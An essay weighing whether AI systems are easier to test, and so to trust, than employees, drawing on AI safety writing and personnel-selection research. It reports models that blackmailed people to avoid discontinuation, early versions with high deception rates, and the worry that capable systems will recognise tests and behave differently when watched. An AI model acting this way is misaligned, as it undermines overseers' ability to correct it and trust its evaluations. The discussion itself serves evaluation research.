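# Are AI systems easier to test than human employees, and does that make them easier to trust?

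## The claim that AI systems can be tested more thoroughly than people

Some researchers hold that developers can test an AI system far more thoroughly than any employer can test a person, so trust in the system can rest on better evidence. Suppose a firm needs someone to approve invoices and release payments. If it hires a person, it reads a CV, holds a few interviews and calls a referee or two, then grants access to the accounts and watches how the first months go. If it uses an AI system, it can first run the system through ten thousand simulated working days, including some when a supplier's bank details change overnight or a message that appears to come from the chief executive demands an urgent transfer. The firm can also replay any of these days with one detail changed, which it could not do with a new hire, and the system will have no memory of the earlier attempt.

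The difference comes from what a model is. A model is a trained AI system, and a very long list of numbers, its weights, determines how it responds to any input. Training sets those numbers. Anyone who holds the file can run as many identical copies as their computers allow, all at once and in separate situations. A saved copy of the weights from one moment in training or use is a checkpoint. An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and evaluations of behaviour mostly look for misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims or habits that its developers did not intend. Ordinary use leaves the weights of most present-day models alone, so a fresh copy starts each evaluation exactly where the last one started. (Identical copies don't always give identical answers, since most systems pick each word partly by chance. Testers repeat a situation many times for that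 reason.)

### Who makes the claim

In September 2023, the machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope compared the ways people control one another with the ways they control AI systems. One advantage he listed on the AI side was that developers can test a trained model in "millions of different situations". He also thought that AI systems make better research subjects than people, because an experimenter can restore a system to its exact original state after each experiment, so one trial doesn't interfere with the next. Whatever works on one copy also works on the others, so Pope argued that a $50 million process for perfectly controlling an AI system would be worth the money, while the same process for a single person would make no economic sense. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan had made a related argument about biased algorithms some years earlier. Pope worried that such controllable systems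 would concentrate power in the few organisations rich enough to build them, and he did not argue that people should trust AI systems more.

Pope then wrote an essay called "AI is easy to control" with Nora Belrose, another machine-learning researcher. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes answered it that December in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. He reported that Pope and Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, and said he was much more pessimistic. Belrose replied in the comments that even if developers could steer a model only with prompts, the text they feed it, "we'd be in a better spot than with humans", because developers can run many controlled experiments. She denied that this depends on AI staying like today's language models, though she and Byrnes disagreed about systems that keep learning while they work.

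Sam Marks, an AI researcher who joined the same discussion, disputed much of the essay, but he granted that people trying to align a neural network have several advantages they lack with humans: access to its internals, better control over its training environment and inputs, better control over the reward signal that steers the training, and a better chance of finding out which techniques work. He was "very optimistic" about staying safe with language models not much smarter than people. He worried about systems far smarter than the smartest humans, which behave well in a controlled laboratory and are then deployed where much of what they do is hard to monitor.

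Pope and Belrose did mean their claim to reach that far. They argued that each generation of controllable AI can help people control the next. Ryan Greenblatt, also writing under Byrnes's post, thought this argument would hold if each generation could make sure that the next was aligned in a fairly strong sense. It doesn't clearly hold if people can only secure safeguards good enough to prevent a catastrophe while the systems do their work. Someone could easily accept a modest version of the claim, about systems of roughly human ability doing something like the payments job, and reject a much more ambitious one about their successors, as Marks more or less did.

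In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says it is plausible that AI systems will soon undergo "much more extensive behavioral evaluation than humans undergo", even where people care most about whether they can trust the humans. He notes that psychology already depends heavily on watching behaviour, and that controlled experiments on humans are slow, expensive, often artificial, and restricted by law and ethics. Experiments on AI systems run at computer speed and may cost little. If testers also have tools for looking inside the systems, he suspects it "may not be that hard" to reach a point where one trusts a roughly human-level system more than a person to turn down a chance to take over the world. He adds that testing on this scale would need a great deal of AI labour, because human testers could not manage it alone.

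Jan Leike, who works on alignment at the AI developer Anthropic, comes close to making the same comparison in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He aims for a model that is as good at alignment research as human alignment researchers, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. He bases his optimism partly on tests and corrections that Anthropic carried out in 2025, whereas Carlsmith mostly described what testers could do.

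### Five operations

People who make this claim tend to conflate several different things one can do to a model. These yield different kinds of evidence, and one yields hardly any, so it helps to consider them separately.

The simplest kind of test is a staged situation. Testers write a scenario like those the system will meet at work, run it many times, count the outcomes, and vary the details. If a model blackmails someone in one of these scenarios, testers can then study similar scenarios intensively, as Carlsmith describes, changing one feature after another until they know which ones cause the behaviour. He calls a system's full range of behaviour across every input that is safe and available for testing its "accessible behavioral profile". He imagines a button that displays a summary of this profile, which developers could press after each round of training or each design change to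 see how the system's behaviour had changed.

Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs or situations that make a system misbehave. Simulating ordinary working days shows roughly how often the system goes wrong in ordinary work, whereas a red team tries to find out whether anything at all will make it go wrong. In the payments example, a red team might spend a month trying to get the system to pay a supplier that doesn't exist. Pope pointed out that attackers have advantages here that a con artist lacks with a human victim. They can try one prompt after another without the system detecting the repetition, and can often use the model's internals to work out which prompt would work best on that model.

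AI systems now do part of the testing. In the automated audits that Leike describes, an auditing agent receives a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or a shutdown that will go ahead unless humans are harmed. The agent tries to get the model under test to behave badly, and a separate model judges the transcript. Leike calls the method very imperfect but also the best measure of alignment available.

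Inspection examines what produces a system's behaviour. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings to find out what it represents and why it acts as it does. One of its tools, the probe, is a small classifier that detects a single property, such as deception, from the model's internal activity. Many models also write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and overseers can read it. Carlsmith notes that for people there is no transparent record of a colleague's thinking, and no very useful lie detector that works directly on the brain. He also notes that a chain of thought often doesn't accurately reflect the process that produced the answer.

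With rollback, a firm replaces a deployed model with an earlier checkpoint. If the payments system starts approving odd invoices after an update, the firm can return to the previous version. This remedies the problem but on its own teaches the firm very little. Pope had a different use in mind, restoring a system so that the next experiment has a clean start, which makes the results of staged situations easier to interpret. Belrose described a third use. She wrote that while a system is still working through a long piece of reasoning, its overseers can cut it short, make it explain itself in human language or return it to a previous state.

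That leaves retraining, which is further training meant to change how an existing model behaves. It is easy to confuse with inspection, and the confusion goes back to Pope and Belrose's essay, which calls AI systems "white boxes". A critic took this as a claim that people understand how the systems work internally. The reply in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, evidently written by Pope, is that the phrase concerns optimisation and has almost nothing to do with interpretability. A training procedure with access to the weights can calculate how to adjust them to make the wanted behaviour more likely, even if the person using it doesn't understand the system's internal workings. An employer trying to reform a dishonest clerk has no such access, and can only change what the clerk sees, hears and gets paid.

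Leike gives an example of retraining. Several models from 2025 would blackmail people to prevent their own discontinuation. Anthropic made some new training examples, prompts for reinforcement learning (training by reward) and synthetic data for the system that assigns the reward. Starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, Anthropic measured essentially no misbehaviour of this kind, and that was still true when Leike wrote. He adds in a footnote that it would also be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as capable.

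### Testable, tested, trustworthy

*Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is a person's decision or disposition to rely on a system in a given context, from trustworthiness, which consists of the properties of the system that justify relying on it. The paper is about AI systems that write code, but the distinction extends easily to clerks, since a firm can trust a dishonest clerk or refuse to trust an honest one.

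A system that could be tested has been tested only when somebody has run the tests on the version in use and for the sort of work it will do. A firm that licenses a very testable model on Monday and gives it the company accounts on Tuesday has not tested it.

Much of the writing in support of the claim is about tests that could be run, rather than tests that have been run. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on what may go wrong when many AI systems interact, notes that the same code can run many times on different inputs, so people or other AI agents could simulate an agent before deploying it, or even before an individual interaction with it. In theory, this provably reduces the losses that come from mistrust. The report adds that, apart from a few early exceptions, researchers have yet to study these abilities in real-world strategic agents. Carlsmith is also careful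 to say that the vast quantity of behavioural data he describes is available "if we choose to gather it".

Testing can lower trust as well as raise it. According to Leike, early versions of Claude Opus 4 reached record rates of deception, and Anthropic mitigated most of that before release. The tests gave Anthropic good grounds to distrust those early versions. Thorough testing ought to make trust follow trustworthiness more closely, which means less trust in a bad system.

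### The argument in four premises

Put together, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Developers, or the firms that deploy models, can do these five things to a model, and no employer can do them to a person.
2. What the operations reveal about a model predicts how it will behave in real use.
3. When they reveal a fault, developers can correct it.
4. Trust in people has no other grounds that make up the difference.

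Therefore trust in an AI system can be better grounded than trust in a person.

Trust is better grounded the more it rests on evidence that would have come out differently if the trust were misplaced. For example, if an employer writes the same warm reference for everyone who leaves on good terms, an honest bookkeeper and an undetected embezzler will both get one, so the letter does little to distinguish them. An exercise in which embezzlers usually take the money and honest people usually leave it would distinguish them much better. Likewise, ten thousand clean runs support trust in a model only to the extent that an untrustworthy model would have produced fewer.

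On this definition, the conclusion is only comparative. A firm could have better grounds for trusting its payments model than its bookkeeper and still not have enough to trust either. Carlsmith distinguishes two standards for understanding an AI system. The first is understanding it about as well as people understand another human. The second is understanding it well enough to feel comfortable giving it a catastrophically dangerous option, and he says this is the standard that matters in the end.

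Some of the premises also have much more support than others. Marks, Carlsmith and Pope agree on most of the first, although it combines two kinds of obstacle to testing people. Some obstacles would remain whatever the law allowed, because no employer can copy a bookkeeper or restore her to an earlier state. Others come from rights and decency. An employer could stage many more deceptions for its staff than it does, but it refrains because they would sue or leave. Pope counts AI's lack of such protections among its advantages as a research subject. Carlsmith adds that AI systems might warrant moral concern, which would also limit what testers may do to them.

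Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. Marks worries that a system may behave well in the laboratory but differently outside it, and Carlsmith treats a version of this problem, which he calls "generalization without room for mistakes", as the central difficulty of the field. Testers cannot safely give a system a real chance to cause a catastrophe to see whether it would refuse, so they have to infer the answer from safe situations. A test with a forged invoice in a simulated office raises a much milder form of the problem, because the firm can survive a wrong inference.

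Leike's results support the third premise, but he states a limit to them. Developers can still read and understand what present models produce, and he expects many current methods to stop working in the same way once they can't. Carlsmith describes another way correction can fail, in which each round of retraining removes the bad behaviour a red team has just found, but new problems keep appearing elsewhere. He thinks a red team making an adequate effort should at least be able to tell that this is happening.

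Hardly anyone argues for the fourth premise directly, and the people who make the claim say things that count against it. Carlsmith is quite confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, though Bob has never had the chance and nobody has tested how he would behave. He grants that people understand one another partly through introspection and long historical experience, neither of which carries over to AI. Pope considered the objection that humanity has had millennia of practice at controlling humans, and that humans can expect other humans to have values like their own. He said he basically accepted it, but thought AI systems might plausibly have caught up by the time of GPT-4 in 2023.

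## What trust in an employee rests on

Most employers would struggle to say what evidence they have that a particular bookkeeper is honest. They do test applicants, though, and psychologists have measured for decades how well those tests predict what people do once hired. The tests predict behavior fairly weakly, and they are especially weak at predicting theft, which matters most to a firm hiring someone to release payments.

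### How well selection tests predict performance

The standard measure of a selection test is its validity coefficient, the correlation between people's scores and their later conduct or performance at work. A coefficient of 1 would mean that the scores predict performance exactly, and 0 would mean that they don't help predict it.

Squaring the coefficient gives the share of the variance in performance that the test explains. When test scores and performance are both scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the best straight-line forecast for an applicant who scores x is r times x, where r is the coefficient. These forecasts have a variance of r² across all applicants, because x has a variance of 1. Performance also has a variance of 1, so the forecasts account for r² of it, and the remaining 1 − r² is variation among people who got the same score.

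With a coefficient of 0.42, for example, the scores explain about 18% of the variance in performance. Among applicants with the same score, the standard deviation of performance is still 91% of what it is among applicants in general. If a firm picks two applicants at random and hires the one with the higher score, that person will be the better worker about 64% of the time, assuming scores and performance both follow a bell curve. A coin toss would pick the better worker 50% of the time. A retailer that hires thousands of people a year gains a lot from those odds, while a firm that needs one person to look after its accounts gains much less.

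For a long time the usual source for such coefficients was Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2021, published in a journal in 2022) that many of the accepted values were too high because of a faulty correction. Employers tend to reject the applicants who do worst on a test, so a study of the people they hired covers a narrower range of scores than the applicant pool, which makes the correlation look weaker. Researchers therefore adjust it upwards. But in about four in five studies, the people taking the test already had the job and their employer had chosen them in some other way, so there was usually little narrowing to correct for. Analysts had nevertheless applied a large correction taken from studies of applicants.

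Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compare the old and new estimates in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same planned questions. In a work sample, the applicant does a piece of the job while somebody marks it. An assessment centre is a series of simulated work exercises. Integrity tests are questionnaires meant to predict honesty and dependability.

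| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 11% |
| Assessment centre | 0.37 | 0.33 | 11% |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 10% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 4% |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | under 1% |

The firm in the payments example read a CV and held a few interviews. If the interviews were ordinary conversations, they explain about 4% of the variation in how well people do the job. The years of experience listed on the CV explain almost none of it.

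These are averages, and results vary widely between studies. For structured interviews, Sackett and colleagues put the middle 80% of values between 0.18 and 0.66. For integrity tests, the bottom of that range is 0.05, so some employers probably gain almost nothing from them. Combining methods helps, but a battery of six, including structured interviews, integrity tests and a test of cognitive ability, reached 0.61, which is still only 37% of the variance. Most of the methods near the top of the full list use samples of the job or direct questions about it, and they tend to do better than measures of general traits such as personality. This is mildly encouraging for testing AI systems by simulating the work they will do.

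Oh, Le and Roth criticized the revision, pointing out that a narrowed range can distort studies of current employees too. Sackett and colleagues agree that it can if the employer originally chose its staff by a method very similar to the test and hired a tenth of the applicants or fewer, but they find it implausible that the typical study was like that. Others have called it premature to demote intelligence tests, whose estimated correlation with job performance fell from 0.51 to 0.31 and then, in a newer set of studies, to 0.23. *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix* builds on the lower estimates, but it is by the same four researchers as the revision, so it isn't independent confirmation. Even on the old figures, no single method in the table explained as much as 30% of the variance in job performance.

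All of these coefficients also concern overall job performance, and Sackett and colleagues complain that it is often unclear what the ratings covered. Some studies used a single overall score. A bookkeeper who embezzles carefully could have excellent ratings until someone discovers the theft.

### Questionnaires about honesty

Integrity tests are at least meant to measure trustworthiness. In overt tests, people answer direct questions about their attitudes to theft and sometimes about past thefts. Other integrity tests look like ordinary personality questionnaires and measure traits like dependability. Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt pooled 665 validity coefficients from studies of both kinds in *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (1992), and published the work as *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993).

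How well the tests predicted misconduct depended on who reported it. The average coefficient was 0.58 when people admitted misconduct themselves, but 0.32 when the evidence came from outside sources such as company records, cash shortages or supervisors. The most relevant case for an employer is when applicants take the test and somebody else later detects a theft. For overt tests, the coefficient in that case was 0.13, which means that scores explained less than 2% of the variance. Ones and colleagues thought this figure might be somewhat too low because theft records are unreliable, but even a very pessimistic assumption about their reliability raised it only to 0.20.

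The tests were better at predicting misbehaviour in general, which includes absence, lateness and broken rules as well as theft. The figures for applicants, using outside evidence, were 0.39 for overt tests and 0.29 for the personality type. Ones and colleagues suspect that the questionnaires measure general conscientiousness more than a specific tendency to steal. A firm may well want conscientious staff, but it would have trouble catching an embezzler who was conscientious.

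It's hard to know how far to believe the self-reports. Employers don't catch every thief, so even a test that identified thieves perfectly would correlate imperfectly with their records. Ones and colleagues also cite research on young offenders in which admissions correlated at about 0.50 with actual behaviour, which is far from worthless. But all the studies that relied on admissions collected them from the same people who took the test, at about the same time. Someone who hides her thefts on the questionnaire will probably hide them from the researcher too, so her two answers will agree but both be false. Among current employees who took overt tests and reported their own misbehaviour of all kinds, the corrected correlation was 0.99. No questionnaire predicts conduct that well, and the figure presumably reflects people giving consistent accounts of themselves.

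In *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis with stricter rules for including studies. They found a similar gap across 104 studies, with 0.42 for self-reported misconduct, 0.15 for misconduct in employee records and 0.11 for misconduct reported by others. For job performance, the overall figure was only 0.15, about half the revised estimate in the table. It was 0.27 in studies by the tests' publishers and 0.12 in all other studies.

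Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran (2012) objected in *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well* that the new analysis used only part of the available data and included some scales that weren't integrity tests. Van Iddekinge and colleagues replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30% of the older studies they could obtain met their standards. Some of the excluded studies used polygraph results as the measure of dishonesty and reported coefficients as high as 0.80. Sackett and Schmitt (2012) concluded in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity* that nobody could tell why the two analyses disagreed, because neither had documented its individual data points in enough detail.

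Whichever side of the dispute is right, a good score on an integrity test is weak evidence that a particular applicant for the payments job won't steal.

### Ten spies among ten thousand employees

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily signs while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner infers from the chart whether the person is lying. The US Department of Energy used it to screen laboratory staff for spies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific committee's report, examined whether such screening could work. Much of its answer depends on the base rate, or how common a trait or event is in the group being tested.

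The committee imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed the polygraph had an accuracy index of 0.90, which means roughly that if one liar and one truthful person took the test, the liar's chart would look more deceptive nine times out of ten. The committee thought real polygraph screening would be less accurate than this.

Someone still has to decide how suspicious a chart must look before the employee fails. If the agency sets the bar low enough to catch 8 of the 10 spies, 1,598 loyal employees fail as well. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a person who fails is a spy is

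(0.8 × 0.001) ÷ (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.16 × 0.999) ≈ 0.005

where 0.8 is the share of spies who fail, 0.16 is the share of loyal employees who fail, and 0.001 is the base rate. That is 1 in 200. The agency could raise the bar until only 39 loyal employees fail, but then it catches 2 spies and gives the other 8 a clean result. With the bar in that position the test classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly, which sounds superb until one notices that an agency that passed everybody, without testing anyone, would be right about 99.9% of them.

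The problem is mostly that spies are rare. The committee ran the same imaginary test on 10,000 criminal suspects, 5,000 of them guilty. Even with the low bar, 83% of those who fail are guilty. When only 1 person in 1,000 is guilty, about a thousand times as many innocent people fail for each guilty person who fails as when 1 in 2 is guilty. The same is true of any detector of similar accuracy, including a probe that reads a model's internal activity.

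Passing the test does offer some reassurance. With the low bar, 2 of the 8,394 people who pass are spies, or about 1 in 4,200, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the test. But the agency could already be 99.9% sure, without testing, that any given employee was not a spy.

Real polygraphs are worse than the imaginary one, probably much worse. The committee estimated accuracy from 57 studies, all involving specific incidents, typically mock crimes in a laboratory. An examiner screening staff has no specific incident to ask about, only general questions such as whether the person has ever revealed secrets, and an honest person may be unsure of the answer. Anxiety about the test can also produce the same bodily signs as lying. The committee worried that trained spies might learn to control these signs. It concluded that polygraph screening left the department with an unacceptable choice between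 accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many serious threats.

It did acknowledge that screening may deter people and prompt confessions. Those benefits depend on people believing that the polygraph works, whether or not it does, and the same belief can lead an agency to relax its other precautions. In October 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the department issued a regulation that stopped it from using polygraphs to screen people without specific cause. A later review, *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019), found that the quality of the research had changed little and that the committee's main conclusions still held.

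The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 generally forbids most private employers in the United States to require, request or even suggest a lie detector test, according to the Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #36* (2008). The Act doesn't cover government employers, and it makes exceptions for certain jobs with security firms and with companies that handle controlled drugs. Private employers may also use a polygraph to investigate a theft or other loss if they reasonably suspect an employee who had access to the property. So the firm in the payments example can't ask an applicant to take the test. If it hires her and later reasonably suspects her when money goes missing, it can ask her to take one, though she can refuse.

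### Staged tests of people

Some employers stage tests of their employees' honesty. In one test that New York's police department ran on its own staff, an undercover officer pretended to be drunk in a car parked illegally near a fire hydrant. Another officer, who thought he was dealing with a civilian, took $20 from the car and later pleaded guilty to a disciplinary charge. This is close to what testers do with an AI model, since the temptation looked real and the officer didn't know anyone was watching.

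According to an abstract in the library of the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs, the police department aims some of these integrity tests (unrelated to the questionnaires of the same name) at officers it already suspects and runs others at random. Random tests face the same low base rates as a search for spies, but they avoid much of the polygraph's problem with false positives, because an honest officer hardly ever takes $20 from a drunk by accident. Failing is therefore strong evidence that an officer is dishonest. Passing is weaker evidence of honesty, since a corrupt officer might leave the money alone because the sum is too small, his partner is standing there, or he only takes bribes.

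A failure rate from random tests would be very useful because it would show how common petty theft is among officers whom nobody suspects. Arrests give only a crude idea of how often officers break the law. Baker and McGinty (2010) reported in the *New York Times* that nearly 2,000 of the city's officers were arrested between 1992 and 2008, an average of 119 a year, or well under 1% of a force of tens of thousands. The figure comes from the department's internal reports. It includes offences unrelated to police work and leaves out any that nobody discovered.

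Few employers copy the police, because such tests take a lot of work and are hard to repeat. The hydrant test needed an undercover officer, a car and a camera, and it produced one observation of one man. To learn how he behaves with $200, or at the end of a double shift, the department would have to stage another test without him recognising it. He probably would recognise it, and so would his colleagues, because word spreads quickly around a police station when an officer loses his job over a test. Officers would then know that any drunk with loose cash might be a test. The department may be happy about this, since officers who suspect a test behave better, but it then learns less from each later pass about what they do when they feel sure no one is watching. Some writers on AI expect capable systems to make their own tests less informative in much the same way.

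Assessment centres are a gentler and more common kind of staged test, which employers use mostly for managers. Candidates might deal with a pile of urgent messages or act out a meeting with an angry customer while trained assessors take notes. The coefficient of 0.33 shows that the results carry over to the job to some extent, and an older analysis that Sackett and colleagues cite found that they carry over better when the assessors include both psychologists and managers. But the candidates know they are being assessed. Sackett and colleagues distinguish maximum performance, what people can do when they try their hardest for a short time under observation, from typical performance, what they do over months of ordinary work. An assessment centre probably measures something nearer the maximum. Trust in a bookkeeper depends much more on what she typically does, including whether she steals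 when she isn't being watched.

Probation is closer to ordinary work. The new bookkeeper does real work for some months, perhaps with a low limit on the payments she can release alone, and the firm can let her go fairly easily if it is dissatisfied. This should expose carelessness or habitual lateness, which are hard to suppress for long. It is poor at exposing someone who intends to steal later, because she knows when the probation ends and has reason to wait. It also requires months of salary and supervision for each person.

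### Grounds that are not tests

In the spy example, the agency could be very sure of each employee before it tested anyone, because spies are rare. A lot of everyday trust also rests on low base rates. The National Research Council noted that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history, and thought the base rate would still be low if there were ten times as many serious threats as the press had reported. But these rates come from workplaces with audits, locks and colleagues, so they can't show how many people would betray an employer if they were certain to get away with it.

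Models have nothing quite like this. There are far fewer models than bookkeepers, and each new one comes out of a somewhat different training process, so the record of earlier models is an unreliable guide to the next. Running more copies doesn't add to the population, because a thousand copies of one model are more like one clerk at a thousand desks than a thousand clerks. Suppose that one clerk in a thousand would divert a payment given the right chance. A firm with a thousand clerks should expect about one thief. If instead there is one chance in a thousand that a model would do it, then almost certainly none of a firm's thousand copies would, but there is a small chance that all of them would.

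Carlsmith's confidence that his friend Bob wouldn't kill him has a different source. People know from their own experience what temptation, shame and the fear of discovery are like, so they can guess fairly well how these will affect someone else. An employer who has never met an applicant can assume that she would feel uneasy about robbing people who have been kind to her, and that she wants a quiet life more than a stranger's money. Confidence tricksters exploit the fact that such guesses are sometimes badly wrong about an individual, but the guesses are right often enough that most people rely on them all day without noticing.

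One might argue that language models share some of this psychology. They first learn to predict enormous amounts of human writing, which requires capturing a good deal about how people reason, including about promises, debts and other people's money. Developers then train them to act as a helpful and honest assistant, a character drawn from that human writing. On this view, an employer can expect roughly human reactions from a model, or at least more human ones than from a machine that learned to handle payments only by trial and error.

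Human writing includes the words of embezzlers, so a model that can predict an honest bookkeeper's letters can also predict a fraudster's. Whether the model itself is honest depends on its further training. Leike's remark that it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude, just as capable, suggests that learning from human writing doesn't settle the matter. When a job applicant talks about honesty the way honest people do, her words are some evidence of her motives, because she has a body, a childhood and a need for friends like theirs, and these usually produce the motives along with the talk. A model comes to talk that way through a different process, so we can't assume the motives come too. Even among people, the integrity questionnaires agree much better with self-reported misconduct than with recorded misconduct.

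The argument is still some reason to expect that a model will understand what the firm wants, and that many of its mistakes will be ones a person could recognise. But as a reason to expect that the model won't take the money, it is much weaker than the assumption people ordinarily make about one another.

Trust in a particular person probably rests on years of observed conduct more than on anything else. A professor who has worked with a student for years often stops checking her results line by line. In that time the student has had many chances to cut corners. Nobody arranged most of them, and in some cases she couldn't have known that anyone would ever check. Her record is better evidence than a few staged temptations would be, although a patient embezzler can also have a spotless record.

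A model can build a track record too, and very quickly. A popular system may handle more invoices in a week than a bookkeeper does in her career. Since every copy has the same weights, good conduct at one firm is evidence about the same model at another, at least where the work and the instructions are similar. But the record is weak evidence unless someone has checked the work, and it covers only one version of the model. People also change, but usually slowly enough for their colleagues to notice, whereas a developer can replace a model overnight. The firm then has to decide how much of the old record applies to the new model.

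A reference gives a new employer the observations of a previous one, though it is of little use if the previous employer praises everyone. The nearest equivalent for a model is the system card, a developer's published report on the model's capabilities, tests and risks. A system card is usually far more detailed than a reference letter, and it can describe the exact system the firm is about to use. But it is written by the company selling the system. Test publishers found higher coefficients for their own integrity tests than outside researchers did, which is a reason to want outsiders to check system cards too. Other firms that have used the model can provide something closer to an ordinary reference.

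A bookkeeper also has a stake in behaving well. If she steals and the firm finds out, she loses her job and her chance of another in the trade, and she may go to prison. This gives the firm a reason to rely on her even if it knows nothing about her character, as long as she thinks she is reasonably likely to be caught. The deterrent works less well on someone who is desperate or about to leave the country.

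A model has no salary to lose and can't go to prison. Its developer can retrain or withdraw it, but it isn't clear that this prospect gives the model any reason to behave well. It may give the model a reason to misbehave, as it did in the blackmail cases that Leike described. The developer could lose its reputation and a contract, so the firm using the model has some reason to expect that the developer tested it carefully. That is a reason to trust the developer, but it supports trust in the model only as far as the developer's tests can show how the model will behave.

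## Running one system through thousands of staged situations

Once the officer had taken the $20, New York's police department could not have tested him again without fooling him a second time. A tester can return an AI model to the point before the temptation and change the amount of money.

In the payments example, a tester might write a situation in which a regular supplier emails new bank details and asks for $40,000 by the end of the day. The firm's rules require a phone call to the supplier before anyone changes an account number. The tester gives the model this situation and records whether it makes the call. She then starts a fresh copy from the same weights, with no memory of the first run. This copy gets the same material plus one sentence in which a manager mentions that the auditors have finished for the year.

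Because the model picks its words partly by chance, she runs each version 1,000 times. Suppose the model skips the phone call in 10 runs without the extra sentence and in 40 runs with it. The difference is 3 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 1,000 + 0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.007

or 0.7 of a point. A gap more than four times its standard error is very unlikely to be luck, and the two versions differed in nothing else, so the extra sentence caused it. The tester still doesn't know whether the auditors mattered or whether any idle chatter would have had the same effect. She can find out with a third version, in which the manager mentions the weather.

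An employer can't observe how the same person would act both with and without a piece of information. Suppose a bookkeeper hears that the auditors have gone. The effect of the news is the difference between what she does and what she would have done in the same situation without hearing it, and her employer can see only one of the two. If he stages the situation twice, she remembers the first time. If he stages one version for her and the other for a colleague, the two bookkeepers differ in many other ways. Experimenters usually get around this by assigning many people to the two versions at random, so that the other differences roughly cancel out. But this gives only the average effect across the group, so an employer still can't tell how the bookkeeper he is about to hire would react. An average effect of 3 points could mean that every bookkeeper becomes slightly more careless when the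 auditors leave, or that 3 in 100 go from honest to dishonest and the rest don't change at all.

### Two studies of racial bias

In the newspaper column *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Sendhil Mullainathan (2019) compared two studies of bias he had co-written, one of employers and one of health-care software.

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent fictitious résumés to employers who had advertised jobs in Boston and Chicago newspapers. They randomly gave half the résumés distinctively White names and the other half distinctively African-American names, then counted how many applicants the employers called back for an interview.

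The experiment took a lot of preparation. The researchers started with real résumés from job-search websites and removed the names. To use Boston résumés in Chicago and Chicago résumés in Boston, they replaced the schools and employers with ones from the other city. They picked candidate names from Massachusetts birth certificates, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people didn't identify them as African-American names. They also set up phone lines with voicemail greetings, each recorded by someone of the appropriate race and sex. They answered most advertisements with four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and put an African-American name on one of each pair. They sent résumés from July 2001 until January 2002 in Boston and until May 2002 in Chicago.

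Of 2,435 résumés with White names, 9.65% got a callback, compared with 6.45% of the 2,435 with African-American names. A White name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. Better credentials raised the rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for résumés with White names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for those with African-American names, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

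This is strong evidence that employers as a group treated the names differently, but it reveals very little about any particular employer. About 83% of the advertisements produced no callbacks. Employers favoured White applicants in 8.4% of cases and African-American applicants in 3.5%. An employer who called Emily and ignored Lakisha may have been biased, or may have preferred the résumé that happened to have Emily's name on it. The same résumé went out under both kinds of name, but to different employers, so nobody could see what one manager would have done with both versions.

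Earlier researchers had sent pairs of trained actors to interviews, matching them for height, age, dress and manner of speaking. Bertrand and Mullainathan point out that no two actors are identical, that actors know what the study is about and may play up to it, and that hiring them is expensive, so studies use few pairs and one bad match can decide the result. Studies with made-up résumés avoid these problems but measure only callbacks, a cruder outcome than job offers or wages.

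The second study is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). Many American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complicated needs, and use software to decide which patients to consider. The software calculates a risk score from a year of a patient's insurance claims. At the hospital in the study, the programme automatically identified patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile, and prompted doctors to consider any of their patients above the 55th.

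Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, along with medical records showing how ill each patient turned out to be. At the 97th percentile of the scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. To estimate the effect of this gap, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above that cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

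They could also work out why. The software predicted what patients would cost, and its users treated cost as a measure of illness. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But Black patients generated about $1,800 a year less in costs than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had a harder time getting care. The predictions therefore understated Black patients' needs relative to those of White patients.

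| | Employers | Health-care algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers did | Sent 4,870 invented résumés | Compared risk scores with the later health of 49,618 patients |
| What they found | Callbacks of 9.65% and 6.45% | 4.8 and 3.8 chronic conditions at the same score |
| What they learned about the cause | Little about any one employer's reasons | The software predicted cost instead of illness |
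| What they could change | Almost nothing directly | The quantity the software predicts |

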